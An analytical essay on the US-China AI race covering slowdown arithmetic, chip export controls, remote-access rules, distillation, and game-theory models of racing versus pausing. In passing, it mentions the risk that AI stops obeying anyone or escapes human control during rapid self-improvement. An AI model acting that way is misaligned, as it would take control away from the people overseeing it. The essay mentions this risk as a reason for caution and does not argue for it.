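The table applies the formula to several possible leads and shows how long American companies could delay before the lead reached zero.

| Lead in months | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.25 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.5, but China loses at most 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5.3 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 7 | 9.3 | 14 | 13.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 15.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 18.5 |

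The last column accounts for the fact that a constant *s* is too generous for long delays. If following American work is worth 6.5 months to Chinese companies, losing it would set them back 6.5 months once, and they would then continue at their own pace. For a 24-month delay, *s* could then be no higher than 0.27, well below the 0.625 needed with a nine-month lead.

A one-year delay therefore looks possible if the lead is at least seven months and *s* is about 0.5. A two-year delay looks possible only if China also slows down or the lead grows first. The AI Futures Project similarly thinks that a domestic slowdown can gain at most about a year, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

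If America halted development, Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models until they caught up, so *s* would probably be low at the start of a delay. After that, they would have to make further advances on their own. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the question is whether China would go on to push the frontier much further. If he is right, using up the whole lead would be less dangerous than the table suggests.

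Milder kinds of pacing fit easily within the delay that the lead allows. In the earlier example of a company that trains three models a year, a 60-day waiting period delayed each model by 12 to 30 days, or between one and three months a year in total. Even if Chinese companies did not slow down at all, a seven-month lead would cover these delays for more than two years.

American companies could also stop slowing down if Chinese ones got too close. The AI Futures Project relies on this option when it argues that a temporary slowdown would not give China the lead. The safeguard is reasonable, but somebody would have to notice China catching up in time, and a lab that has spent a year on other work cannot return to full speed immediately. Officials would therefore want to keep some of the lead in reserve. With a nine-month lead and an *s* of 0.5, keeping three months in reserve would allow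 a 12-month delay.

### What a lead is worth

How large that reserve should be depends on what a lead is for. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the question is largely psychological, because American officials see Chinese strengths in other areas and conclude that no lead in models is big enough.

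Qian thinks that three of China's commonly cited strengths, electricity, talent and data, don't matter much for pacing. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and Chinese AI companies are short of chips rather than power. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Most AI companies train on largely the same internet, and Chinese text makes up only about 1.1 per cent of it. This argument is convincing for a delay of a year or so, but TIME points out that electricity could become critical if China obtained more chips, which could matter over a longer period.

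Manufacturing is a more serious challenge to Amodei's view. In November Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and one of his fears is military domination through AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that a country with a better model still needs people to mine the minerals, make the parts, train the engineers and move the finished drones to where the fighting is. China is very good at much of this. It accounted for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, according to CIW.

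Astral Codex Ten divides the competition into compute, models and applications, and describes a strategy China could follow. China would accept being a year or two behind in models while it built up its own chip production, and would try to win by putting its slightly worse models into factories, robots and weapons sooner. If AI matters mainly through such applications, a few months' lead in models makes little difference, and the United States could use that time for safety work without much regret. It would have more reason to worry about how slowly its own companies and armed forces adopt AI.

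Some kinds of power do follow directly from having the best model. Hacking is the clearest example because it requires no manufacturing. If a country's models can find weaknesses that no other country's models can, it has an immediate advantage, and its defenders have a few months to repair their own systems before the other side catches up. The six- or seven-month lead that Barry found on cyber tests is therefore more valuable than the same lead in writing essays or designing websites.

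Compute also matters after a model is finished. If two countries have equally good models, the one that can run many times as many copies is more powerful. scaling01 makes this point about newer and older chips. Kimi K3 illustrates how much hardware it can take to serve even one model. Its weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, and the configuration Mozilla lists for serving it uses 64 or more chips. With more compute, the United States would therefore keep a considerable advantage even if a long delay erased its lead in models.

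People disagree about the value of a lead largely because they disagree about how suddenly AI might improve. If models soon begin to improve themselves very quickly, being six months ahead could be decisive. Astral Codex Ten argues that China's leaders would not be so relaxed about trailing by a year or two if they believed this could happen. But AI is also most likely to escape human control if it improves that quickly, which makes hurrying dangerous. Bauschard accuses Amodei of overlooking this danger when discussing China. According to Bauschard, Amodei warns that AI might stop obeying anyone, then treats it as an obedient weapon for whichever country builds it first.

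A larger lead might not make the United States safer either. It could give Washington time to be careful, but it could also convince Beijing that it is running out of time. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough.

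## Export controls and other ways of keeping the lead

A country that slows its own AI development can stay ahead only by holding its rival back. Amodei was making this argument well before he proposed pacing. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that it was "absolutely correct" to object to AI safety laws on the grounds that China would jump ahead. His solution was export controls, which restrict what companies may sell abroad. He said that if controls helped put the United States two years ahead, it could use six months of that lead to make its models safe. He admitted that the idea might be futile.

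Export controls increase the lead slowly. If they cut the pace of Chinese progress by a quarter while American companies carry on at full speed, the lead grows by three months a year. Raising it from seven months to 24 would take more than five years at that rate, and nearly three years even if controls cut China's pace in half. If American companies stopped completely with a seven-month lead, the same quarter cut in China's pace would make that lead last a little over nine months.

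### Limits on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers probably made about a hundred times as many of them (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and buys a lot of chips itself.

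A ban on chip exports takes time to have much effect because China keeps the chips it already has, but its effect grows as new models need larger clusters of newer chips. Companies also find gaps in the rules. The 2022 controls covered chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, which had slower connections, for China. Amodei told ChinaTalk that developers could work around the slower connections when training models. Washington closed the gap in 2023, after many H800s had reached China.

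Other chips arrive illegally. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026). Amodei never expected controls to stop all smuggling. He thought a Chinese company could get tens of thousands of chips but not a million, which would cost close to $100 billion. At that price per chip, the Supermicro servers would have held about 25,000 chips, so smugglers would need 40 such schemes to reach a million.

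The evidence that controls work comes partly from Chinese companies. Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese labs who call the chip shortage a chief constraint, and one who described the effect of supplying American chips as "huge, really huge". These executives want Washington to relax the controls, so they have a reason to stress the harm. The trouble their companies take to get banned chips is stronger evidence. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China is not allowed to buy. This shows how badly the controls leak, but also that Chinese developers still want American chips. The study cannot show whether they smuggled the chips in or rented them abroad.

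### Limits on chipmaking equipment

Controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to stop China from making good chips of its own. The most important machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Chinese factories use older machines instead, and Chhabra says they struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers.

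Limits on chipmaking machines are the slowest to have an effect but could last the longest. Amodei argues that anyone with enough chips can train one model after another, and that this applies even more to anyone with the machines to make chips. China can keep using the machines it has already bought, which is why American officials also want to control repairs and maintenance. It can also still buy some older types, and ASML has told investors to expect about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China.

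Anthropic cites a forecast, based on both companies' plans, that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce four per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and two per cent in 2027. The percentage could fall even if Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia's is growing so fast. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The forecast may be wrong, but Huawei would have to produce many times what it plans to come close to Nvidia's output.

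### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, US export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. Suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so a company that stayed below the limit could not train a frontier model at one site.

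The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by paying someone else to train a model for it. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use.

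A Chinese company could still avoid the rule by renting smaller numbers of chips at several unconnected sites, because the threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. This would not work well for one large training run, but the company could use the chips to generate training data or serve customers. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos, and inspectors may find it hard to tell whether the chips in those systems are being used for something else.

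This measure could work faster than any ban on sales. As Amodei told ChinaTalk, a data centre can cut off a customer instantly, although the customer keeps any model it has already trained. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is at least four times the value of a year of Nvidia's licensed sales to China at their autumn rate. If the forecast is even roughly right, Chinese companies were getting much more compute by renting abroad than by buying chips legally. But Nvidia expects no loss of revenue, because other customers are waiting for the chips.

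### Distillation and stolen weights

American companies can act against distillation within days by closing suspicious accounts. They can also hide a model's raw chain of thought, which makes its outputs less useful for training other models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company majority-owned by a business based in China from using its models, wherever in the world that company is located. Distillers get around such bans with fake accounts. Amodei compares the problem to the rest of cybersecurity, where defenders' work is never finished.

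Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that this kind of copying is illegal, and wants American labs to share what they know about the accounts involved. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved a bill on the subject. A law could deter the American and Singaporean resellers who supply a lab in Hangzhou with access, though it would do little to deter the lab itself. Chip limits also help, because a company still needs a lot of compute to train a model on what it has copied.

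Blocking distillation would make the American lead larger at the start of a later slowdown, but the lead would shrink faster during it. Chinese companies that could no longer learn from American models would lose less when American companies slowed down.

Stolen weights would be worse than distillation, because a thief would get the whole model at once. Slowing down increases this danger, because a company that observes a 60-day waiting period can't use its best model for capabilities research during that time, while a thief could start using a stolen copy immediately. In his June essay on policy, Amodei proposes that the law require strong security for weights and regular tests in which hired experts try to break in. He also wants companies to work with the government against the most capable attackers.

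Anthropic's recent security work shows that a company can strengthen its defences within months. Showing that the defences are good enough is much harder, because a thief can copy a model without removing the original, and the owner may never notice. If a theft succeeded, chip limits would still restrict how many copies of the model the thief could run and how quickly it could train a successor.

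### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May paper describes two possible versions of 2028, the year by which the company expects AI to have become transformative.

In the preferred scenario, Washington has tightened the controls, put more money into enforcement and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. A leap in capability that American labs make in 2028 reaches China in 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, Washington has left gaps in the controls or loosened them. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China deploys AI in its economy and armed forces faster than America does. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI services around the world from data centres that use older chips.

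The two versions differ in how much American compute Chinese companies can buy, smuggle or rent. China's own chip industry stays weak in both. Anthropic cites a study estimating that, with stronger restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead, which implies about 11 months for an 11-fold advantage. The conversion in Astral Codex Ten gives one to two years, which matches Anthropic's range. A 12-month lead is therefore plausible if the controls work, but 24 months is optimistic.

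American companies don't slow down in either version. A lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028 would be about enough for the extra year or two that Amodei wants. But in September 2026 he feared that a dangerous swarm of agents could appear within six to twelve months, so the lead might come too late to allow the delay he considers most urgent.

The paper also has no scenario in which the US tightens the controls and China catches up anyway, either with its own chips or with better training methods. Anthropic argues, much as Epoch's Anson Ho does, that a shortage of compute also slows the search for better methods. That is probably right, but China could still find them unexpectedly.

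### The H200 and the three bills

In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200, the best chip from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the conditions that followed in January. Nvidia could ship China at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers, independent laboratories had to test the chips, and a 25 per cent tariff applied when the chips passed through the United States. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies.

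Beijing then restricted imports to encourage companies to use Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s ended up waiting in Hong Kong. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, those chips could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, which is 20 times the size that marked the frontier in 2025. Several large Chinese internet companies did receive about 10,000 H200s each.

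On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. The company made the decision itself and gave no reason. US rules still allow H200 sales with a licence.

The scandal helped three bills that had been in Congress for months. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei asks Congress in his November essay to put all three into the annual defence bill. The table follows Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

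| Bill | What it would do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote use abroad | The 18-month ban appears to leave out the H200 |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Tracking shows where a chip is, but not who is using it |
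| MATCH Act | Negotiate limits on chipmaking tools with allies, then apply American controls to foreign companies | Companies may service restricted tools in China if they get American permission; an earlier draft banned this |

AI Overwatch would also give Congress more say over exports. The version introduced in the House gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Nvidia has already moved towards what the Chip Security Act would require. On 30 November it said that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to use its tracking software. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

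By 4 December, every congressional leader whose approval was needed had agreed to include the bills in the final defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed at this stage. The new bills have got past that stage, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to accept almost anything in the bill because he wants the military spending. All three measures seem likely to become law, though the administration would still decide how strictly to enforce them.

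### Do controls defeat their own purpose?

Huang has long argued that the United States should not abandon the Chinese market. In April 2026 he called conceding it "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. The companies' engineers also learn to write software for Huawei's hardware. Eventually China would no longer need American chips, and withholding them would give Washington no leverage. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, made a related argument in January, that controlled H200 sales would strengthen America's technology industry.

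Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but that he expected the critical period for AI to fall between 2026 and 2030. Anthropic adds that Beijing started its big programmes to build a chip industry years before the export controls.

The chips stuck in Hong Kong support this reply. Beijing kept out American chips that Washington was willing to sell, so more sales would probably not persuade it to give up on Huawei. But many Chinese companies would still rather buy from Nvidia, and controls turn them into reliable customers for Huawei. So controls do speed up China's chip industry, as the objection says, but probably not by enough to matter before 2030.

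Export controls suit a slowdown of a year or two. If alignment takes the many years that Lifland expects, China's chip industry has time to catch up, and the controls lose their effect while American companies are still holding back.

Controls might also make an agreement with China harder to reach. China has already promised countermeasures against the remote-access rule. Anthropic thinks talks are most likely to succeed when America has a large lead, because America would then have more influence over how China handles safety. However, a large lead would not make China trust America.

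Anthropic's argument leaves out the problem of verification. A chip register would work better for Nvidia's chips than for smuggled or Chinese-made ones, so every Chinese data centre that switches from Nvidia to Huawei makes a future agreement a little harder to check.

As Anthropic argues, when two countries are level in AI, companies feel pressure to release models early and governments hesitate to regulate them. A secure lead relieves that pressure, but nothing in the three bills requires American companies to use the extra time for safety. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would set federal safety standards for powerful models, was still being revised in late November, when the export controls were on track to be included in the defence bill.

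## Whether China would have reason to agree

Export controls can slow China without its consent, but an agreement requires China to consent, which it will do only if slowing down looks better than racing. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when slowing down would look better.

### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The teams also feel some enmity towards each other, ranging from 0, where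 a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses

safety = lead / enmity

or full safety if the result is above 1. If the leader took more precautions than this, the second team could gain by cutting its own and overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Doubling the lead cuts that chance to 40 per cent, and so does halving the enmity.

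This is close to Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. But he concentrates on increasing the lead, while in the formula, making the rivals less hostile helps just as much.

Surprisingly, a race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In one case, two teams are at full enmity, and their capabilities can differ by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. The formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if both know everything, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions.

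This result does not necessarily count against a plan that depends on openness, because the teams in this game cannot make agreements. When two sides have agreed to a limit, an inspector's confirmation that both are keeping to it gives each a reason to continue, while a leaderboard that shows them almost level gives each a reason to exceed it.

### Four ways the game can end

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries. Most of its seven authors work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly outperforms people at virtually all economically relevant work. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

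Each country either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. A country that pauses moves more slowly but may still reach superintelligence first, and nothing goes wrong if it does. A country that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, though the surveys don't yield a single number.

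Four quantities determine what the countries do. The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead in things such as compute and research progress. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The harm from losing control falls on both countries, whoever caused it. A harm of 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good. The last quantity is uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build. When this uncertainty is high, neither side can be confident that a sprint would win, so pausing becomes more attractive.

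Depending on these values, the game has one of four outcomes:

- Both countries pause, because each fears catastrophe too much to race whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony").
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe ("Preemption").
- Both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will cheat ("Trust").
- The leader pauses and the follower sprints, seeing a chance to overtake ("Subversion").

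The appendix gives the exact point at which the follower switches. If the leader is pausing, the follower does best to pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W* / *r*) × (1 − e^(−*r*/*σ*)) × *P* − 1

Here *C* is the cost of losing control, *W* is the winner's advantage, *r* is the 15 per cent risk from racing and *σ* is the uncertainty. *P* is the leader's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, and it rises with the capability gap. In a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (*W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1), two evenly matched countries could both pause once they thought catastrophe was about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If *W* is 0.7, that threshold falls to 0.8. The New Indian Express points out that Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI, wins" amounts to setting *W* at its maximum, which leaves the least room for a deal.

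### An example with numbers

A simpler game shows why the severity of a disaster matters so much. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any of these papers. Winning the race is worth 10, and if both countries pause, each gets 5. If one or both countries race, there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster, which hurts both equally. If only one races, it wins unless disaster strikes. If both race, each has an equal chance of winning, and the loser gets nothing.

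| What the countries do | If disaster costs 10 | If disaster costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 5 each | 5 each |
| One races alone | 6 for the racer, −2 for the other | 2 for the racer, −6 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | −2 each |

The racer's 6 is an 80 per cent chance of winning 10, minus a 20 per cent chance of losing 10.

If disaster counts as a loss of 10, each country does better by racing, whether the other pauses (6 instead of 5) or races (2 instead of −2). So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 5 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios saw among the AI companies.

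If disaster means a loss of 30, racing alone is worth 2 and pausing together is worth 5, so a country that expects its rival to pause will pause as well. The two options are worth the same when the loss is 15, and below that the country would race. But even at a loss of 30, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, since −2 is better than −6. A mutual pause therefore holds only if each country trusts the other to pause.

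The more afraid the two countries are, the less they need to trust each other. If a country rates the harm it fears at 30, pausing is the better choice when it thinks its rival is more than 57 per cent likely to pause. At 50, the threshold falls to 36 per cent. Two badly frightened governments could therefore accept weaker verification than two mildly worried ones.

### What this implies for chip controls

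Chip controls widen the capability gap. A wider gap raises *P* in Roussel and colleagues' formula, which means a disaster would have to be worse before the follower would join a pause. A country far behind will probably lose if both countries pause, so it gives up little by refusing to pause and risking disaster.

The leader's incentives move the other way, because a country with a big lead has more room to be careful. The table combines the two effects, using the preprint's formulas for a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty. The gaps are on a scale where a leader gives up 0.15 by pausing while its rival races. The other columns show how bad a catastrophe must be for each outcome.

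| Capability gap | Both race | Both could pause if they trust each other | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Suppose both governments think catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good. If neither is ahead, they could agree to pause. If the gap between them grows to 0.1, both race, and at 0.2 the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing. Chip controls that widen the gap would therefore prevent a deal. But if both governments think catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning would be good, a wider gap helps. The leader becomes willing to pause without waiting for the follower, and the follower then prefers to pause too, so neither has to trust the other. Whether controls make an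 agreement more likely therefore depends on how much China already fears losing control of AI.

The New Indian Express calls Amodei's essay "a Subversion document" because he expects China to keep going and wants export controls to deny it the chance to overtake. It argues that this situation ends when the follower becomes more afraid of catastrophe, rather than when it gets fewer chips. The formulas support this, since widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the follower's threshold for stopping its sprint from a cost of 3.6 to 3.9.

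Amodei could reply that the controls are meant to make the sprint fail, whether or not China ever stops. This is partly right, since a wider gap makes a sprint less likely to succeed. At a gap of 0.2, a follower who sprints while the leader pauses wins 38 per cent of the time, which means about a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. At a gap of 0.5, the follower wins 3 per cent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is less than half a per cent. But a gap of 0.5 is more than three times what the leader loses by pausing. If the pause set the leader back a year, the leader would need to start more than three years ahead, and most estimates put the United States four to eight months ahead.

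### Where these games go wrong

Roussel and colleagues assume that both countries consider losing control of AI equally bad. Almost everything in their analysis depends on how bad that loss would be, and Beijing's own estimate matters most to whether China would agree. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly perceive the danger, but most of their evidence is Western: American opinion polls, the 2023 pause letter, Britain's AI summit and President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

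The evidence from China is mixed. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Researchers seem to be getting more worried, but only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results alongside any release in the past year.

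The New Indian Express raises a deeper problem with this number. A high enough estimate of the harm from a catastrophe justifies any pause, and the people who want the pause make the estimate. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that an American company with a commercial lead has picked a convenient figure.

The game also has only one round, whereas countries would respond to each other over years. If each generation of AI models were a separate round with the payoffs in the worked example, a cheater would gain 1 in the round where it cheated, then lose 3 in every later round if its rival started racing too. Even with a loss of only 10 from a disaster, a pause could last if the rival noticed cheating quickly and no single round decided the whole race. This reasoning fails if one round might be decisive, as people who expect rapid recursive self-improvement believe.

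Another assumption is that the follower keeps its pace whatever the leader does. ChinaTalk disputes this, since Chinese companies gain speed by following American ones. If an American delay also delays China by half as long, a leader who pauses gives up 0.075 of the gap instead of 0.15. At a gap of 0.2, the sprinting follower's chance of winning then drops from 38 to 22 per cent. The choice between racing and a complete pause is also too simple to represent Amodei's plan, which consists mostly of intermediate measures, such as waiting periods. Roussel and colleagues think a middle option might be rational, but only under very specific circumstances.

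Interests also differ within each country. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government facing an election may not act in the country's long-term interest. A Chinese company that wants to sell its model may have different priorities from the Politburo. Other countries also matter. The New Indian Express observes that every measure in Amodei's essay for slowing China would slow India as well. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' game, where no team knows its own or any other team's capability, increasing the number of fully hostile teams from two to five can raise the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent.

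The most serious omission may be war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list it as a risk alongside losing the race and losing control of AI. They point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is stronger, and both might enter a conflict expecting to win. Roussel and colleagues, who also include Dung, guess that uncertainty about the gap would leave more room for a pause. Both ideas could be right, since a government that doesn't know its position may be more careful about building superintelligence and still misjudge a crisis over Taiwan.

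### Trading a threat for a deal

In these games, the follower compares racing with pausing. Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein expect China to reject a pause that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and to drop the threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries pace their development.

China would have less reason to agree to a pause that kept it permanently in second place. In the worked example, a mutual pause was worth 5 to each side. If a pause that keeps China behind forever is worth only 2 to China, the loss from a disaster would have to be 30, twice as large as before, for China to prefer the pause to racing alone.

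Chinese commentary suggests that China would be wary of a deal that locked in an American lead. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, in the state-run Global Times, warns that the language of arms control could "entrench existing technological disparities in international rules", and calls for constraints on both sides. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a conversation in Beijing in which an American visitor brought up US-Soviet nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis, and his Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Timing gives China another reason to hold out. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* notes that China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, so by slowing down now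 it would accept a limit just as its advantages start to show.

If Salib and Goldstein are right about second place, several of Amodei's proposals look unattractive to Beijing. Under a speed limit that applies equally to both countries, a country that starts eight months behind stays eight months behind. A joint halt also preserves the gap. Under a ceiling on capability, the United States would reach the limit first and then wait while China caught up. China therefore has the most reason to accept a ceiling, but it would be the hardest limit to persuade Washington to accept for the same reason.

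A threat of throttling makes racing less attractive to China. Suppose that throttling would halve China's chance of winning if it raced alone. The table shows how bad a disaster would then have to be for China to prefer a mutual pause.

| | Pause worth 5 to China | Pause worth 2 to China |
|---|---|---|
| China can race freely | 15 | 30 |
| The US throttles China if it races | China prefers the pause at any cost | 10 |

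The throttling has to depend on what China does. If Washington restricts China's chips whether or not it agrees to slow down, both racing and pausing become less attractive, because China would enter the pause weaker and stay weaker. Such controls might therefore help or hurt the chances of an agreement. If Washington instead threatens restrictions and drops the threat in return for an agreement, it makes only racing less attractive. Salib and Goldstein's idea therefore differs from Amodei's use of export controls, even if both rely on the same chips. Amodei wants the controls in order to keep a lead, whereas a negotiator would need to be willing to give some of them up.

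It isn't clear that Washington would be willing to ease its technology controls in exchange for China's agreement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December, describes American policy as at a crossroads between bargaining with the controls and strictly enforcing them. The proposed trade requires both, since China must believe that the restrictions will hurt if it refuses and will ease if it agrees. The measures Congress is adding to the defence bill would make the threat more believable but the promise less so, because a president cannot easily trade away a restriction written into law.

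A threat is also of little use if its effects would take too long to arrive. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank, calls machines for printing chips the strongest point of leverage. China imported about 90 of these machines a year in 2024 and 2025, and at that rate it could approach or even reach parity in making AI chips within a decade. Cutting off the supply would hurt China in the 2030s, which is late for a deal that Amodei wants soon.

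A threat to cut off rented chips could be carried out much faster. The same discussion estimates that Chinese companies could access almost a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres, nearly as much computing power as all the Chinese-designed chips in China. But the United States restricted that access in November without asking for anything in return, so it can now offer licences to restore access but has less access left to threaten to cut off.

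China wants looser export controls, which Washington could offer. This was its clearest request before the September summit, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a newsletter that draws on Nikkei and Reuters. China also wanted access to the fast memory that AI chips need. But Beijing refused to let in most of the H200s, so it seems to want American technology without depending on it. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that tighter controls slowed Chinese progress within weeks. If so, the threat of tighter controls is powerful, though a few weeks is a short time to measure their effect.

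### Objections to bargaining

CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by a former State Department expert on arms control with Russia, says the Chinese government is unlikely to make serious commitments on AI safety or keep them. It recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure. The pressure could serve as the threat in Salib and Goldstein's trade, but China has no reason to make concessions if the pressure will continue whatever it does.

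Others doubt that a threat is necessary. In the CFR interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls the belief that China would not slow down if America did "complete BS". Rendall and colleagues claim more cautiously that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that America should avoid provoking it. If they are right, throttling might start the race it was meant to prevent. They also warn that weaker states losing ground may be tempted to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. Washington could avoid this damage if the threat worked, but would otherwise have to back down or carry it out.

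Salib and Goldstein used to emphasise cooperation more than threats. After DeepSeek released a model in early 2025 that rivalled OpenAI's, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) argued that America's rational response was to collaborate. A month later, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) proposed that both governments back a single laboratory, so that neither country would risk coming second to the other. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend joint projects to reduce enmity. But each government would be sharing its most valuable technology with its main rival, and relations have worsened a good deal since then.

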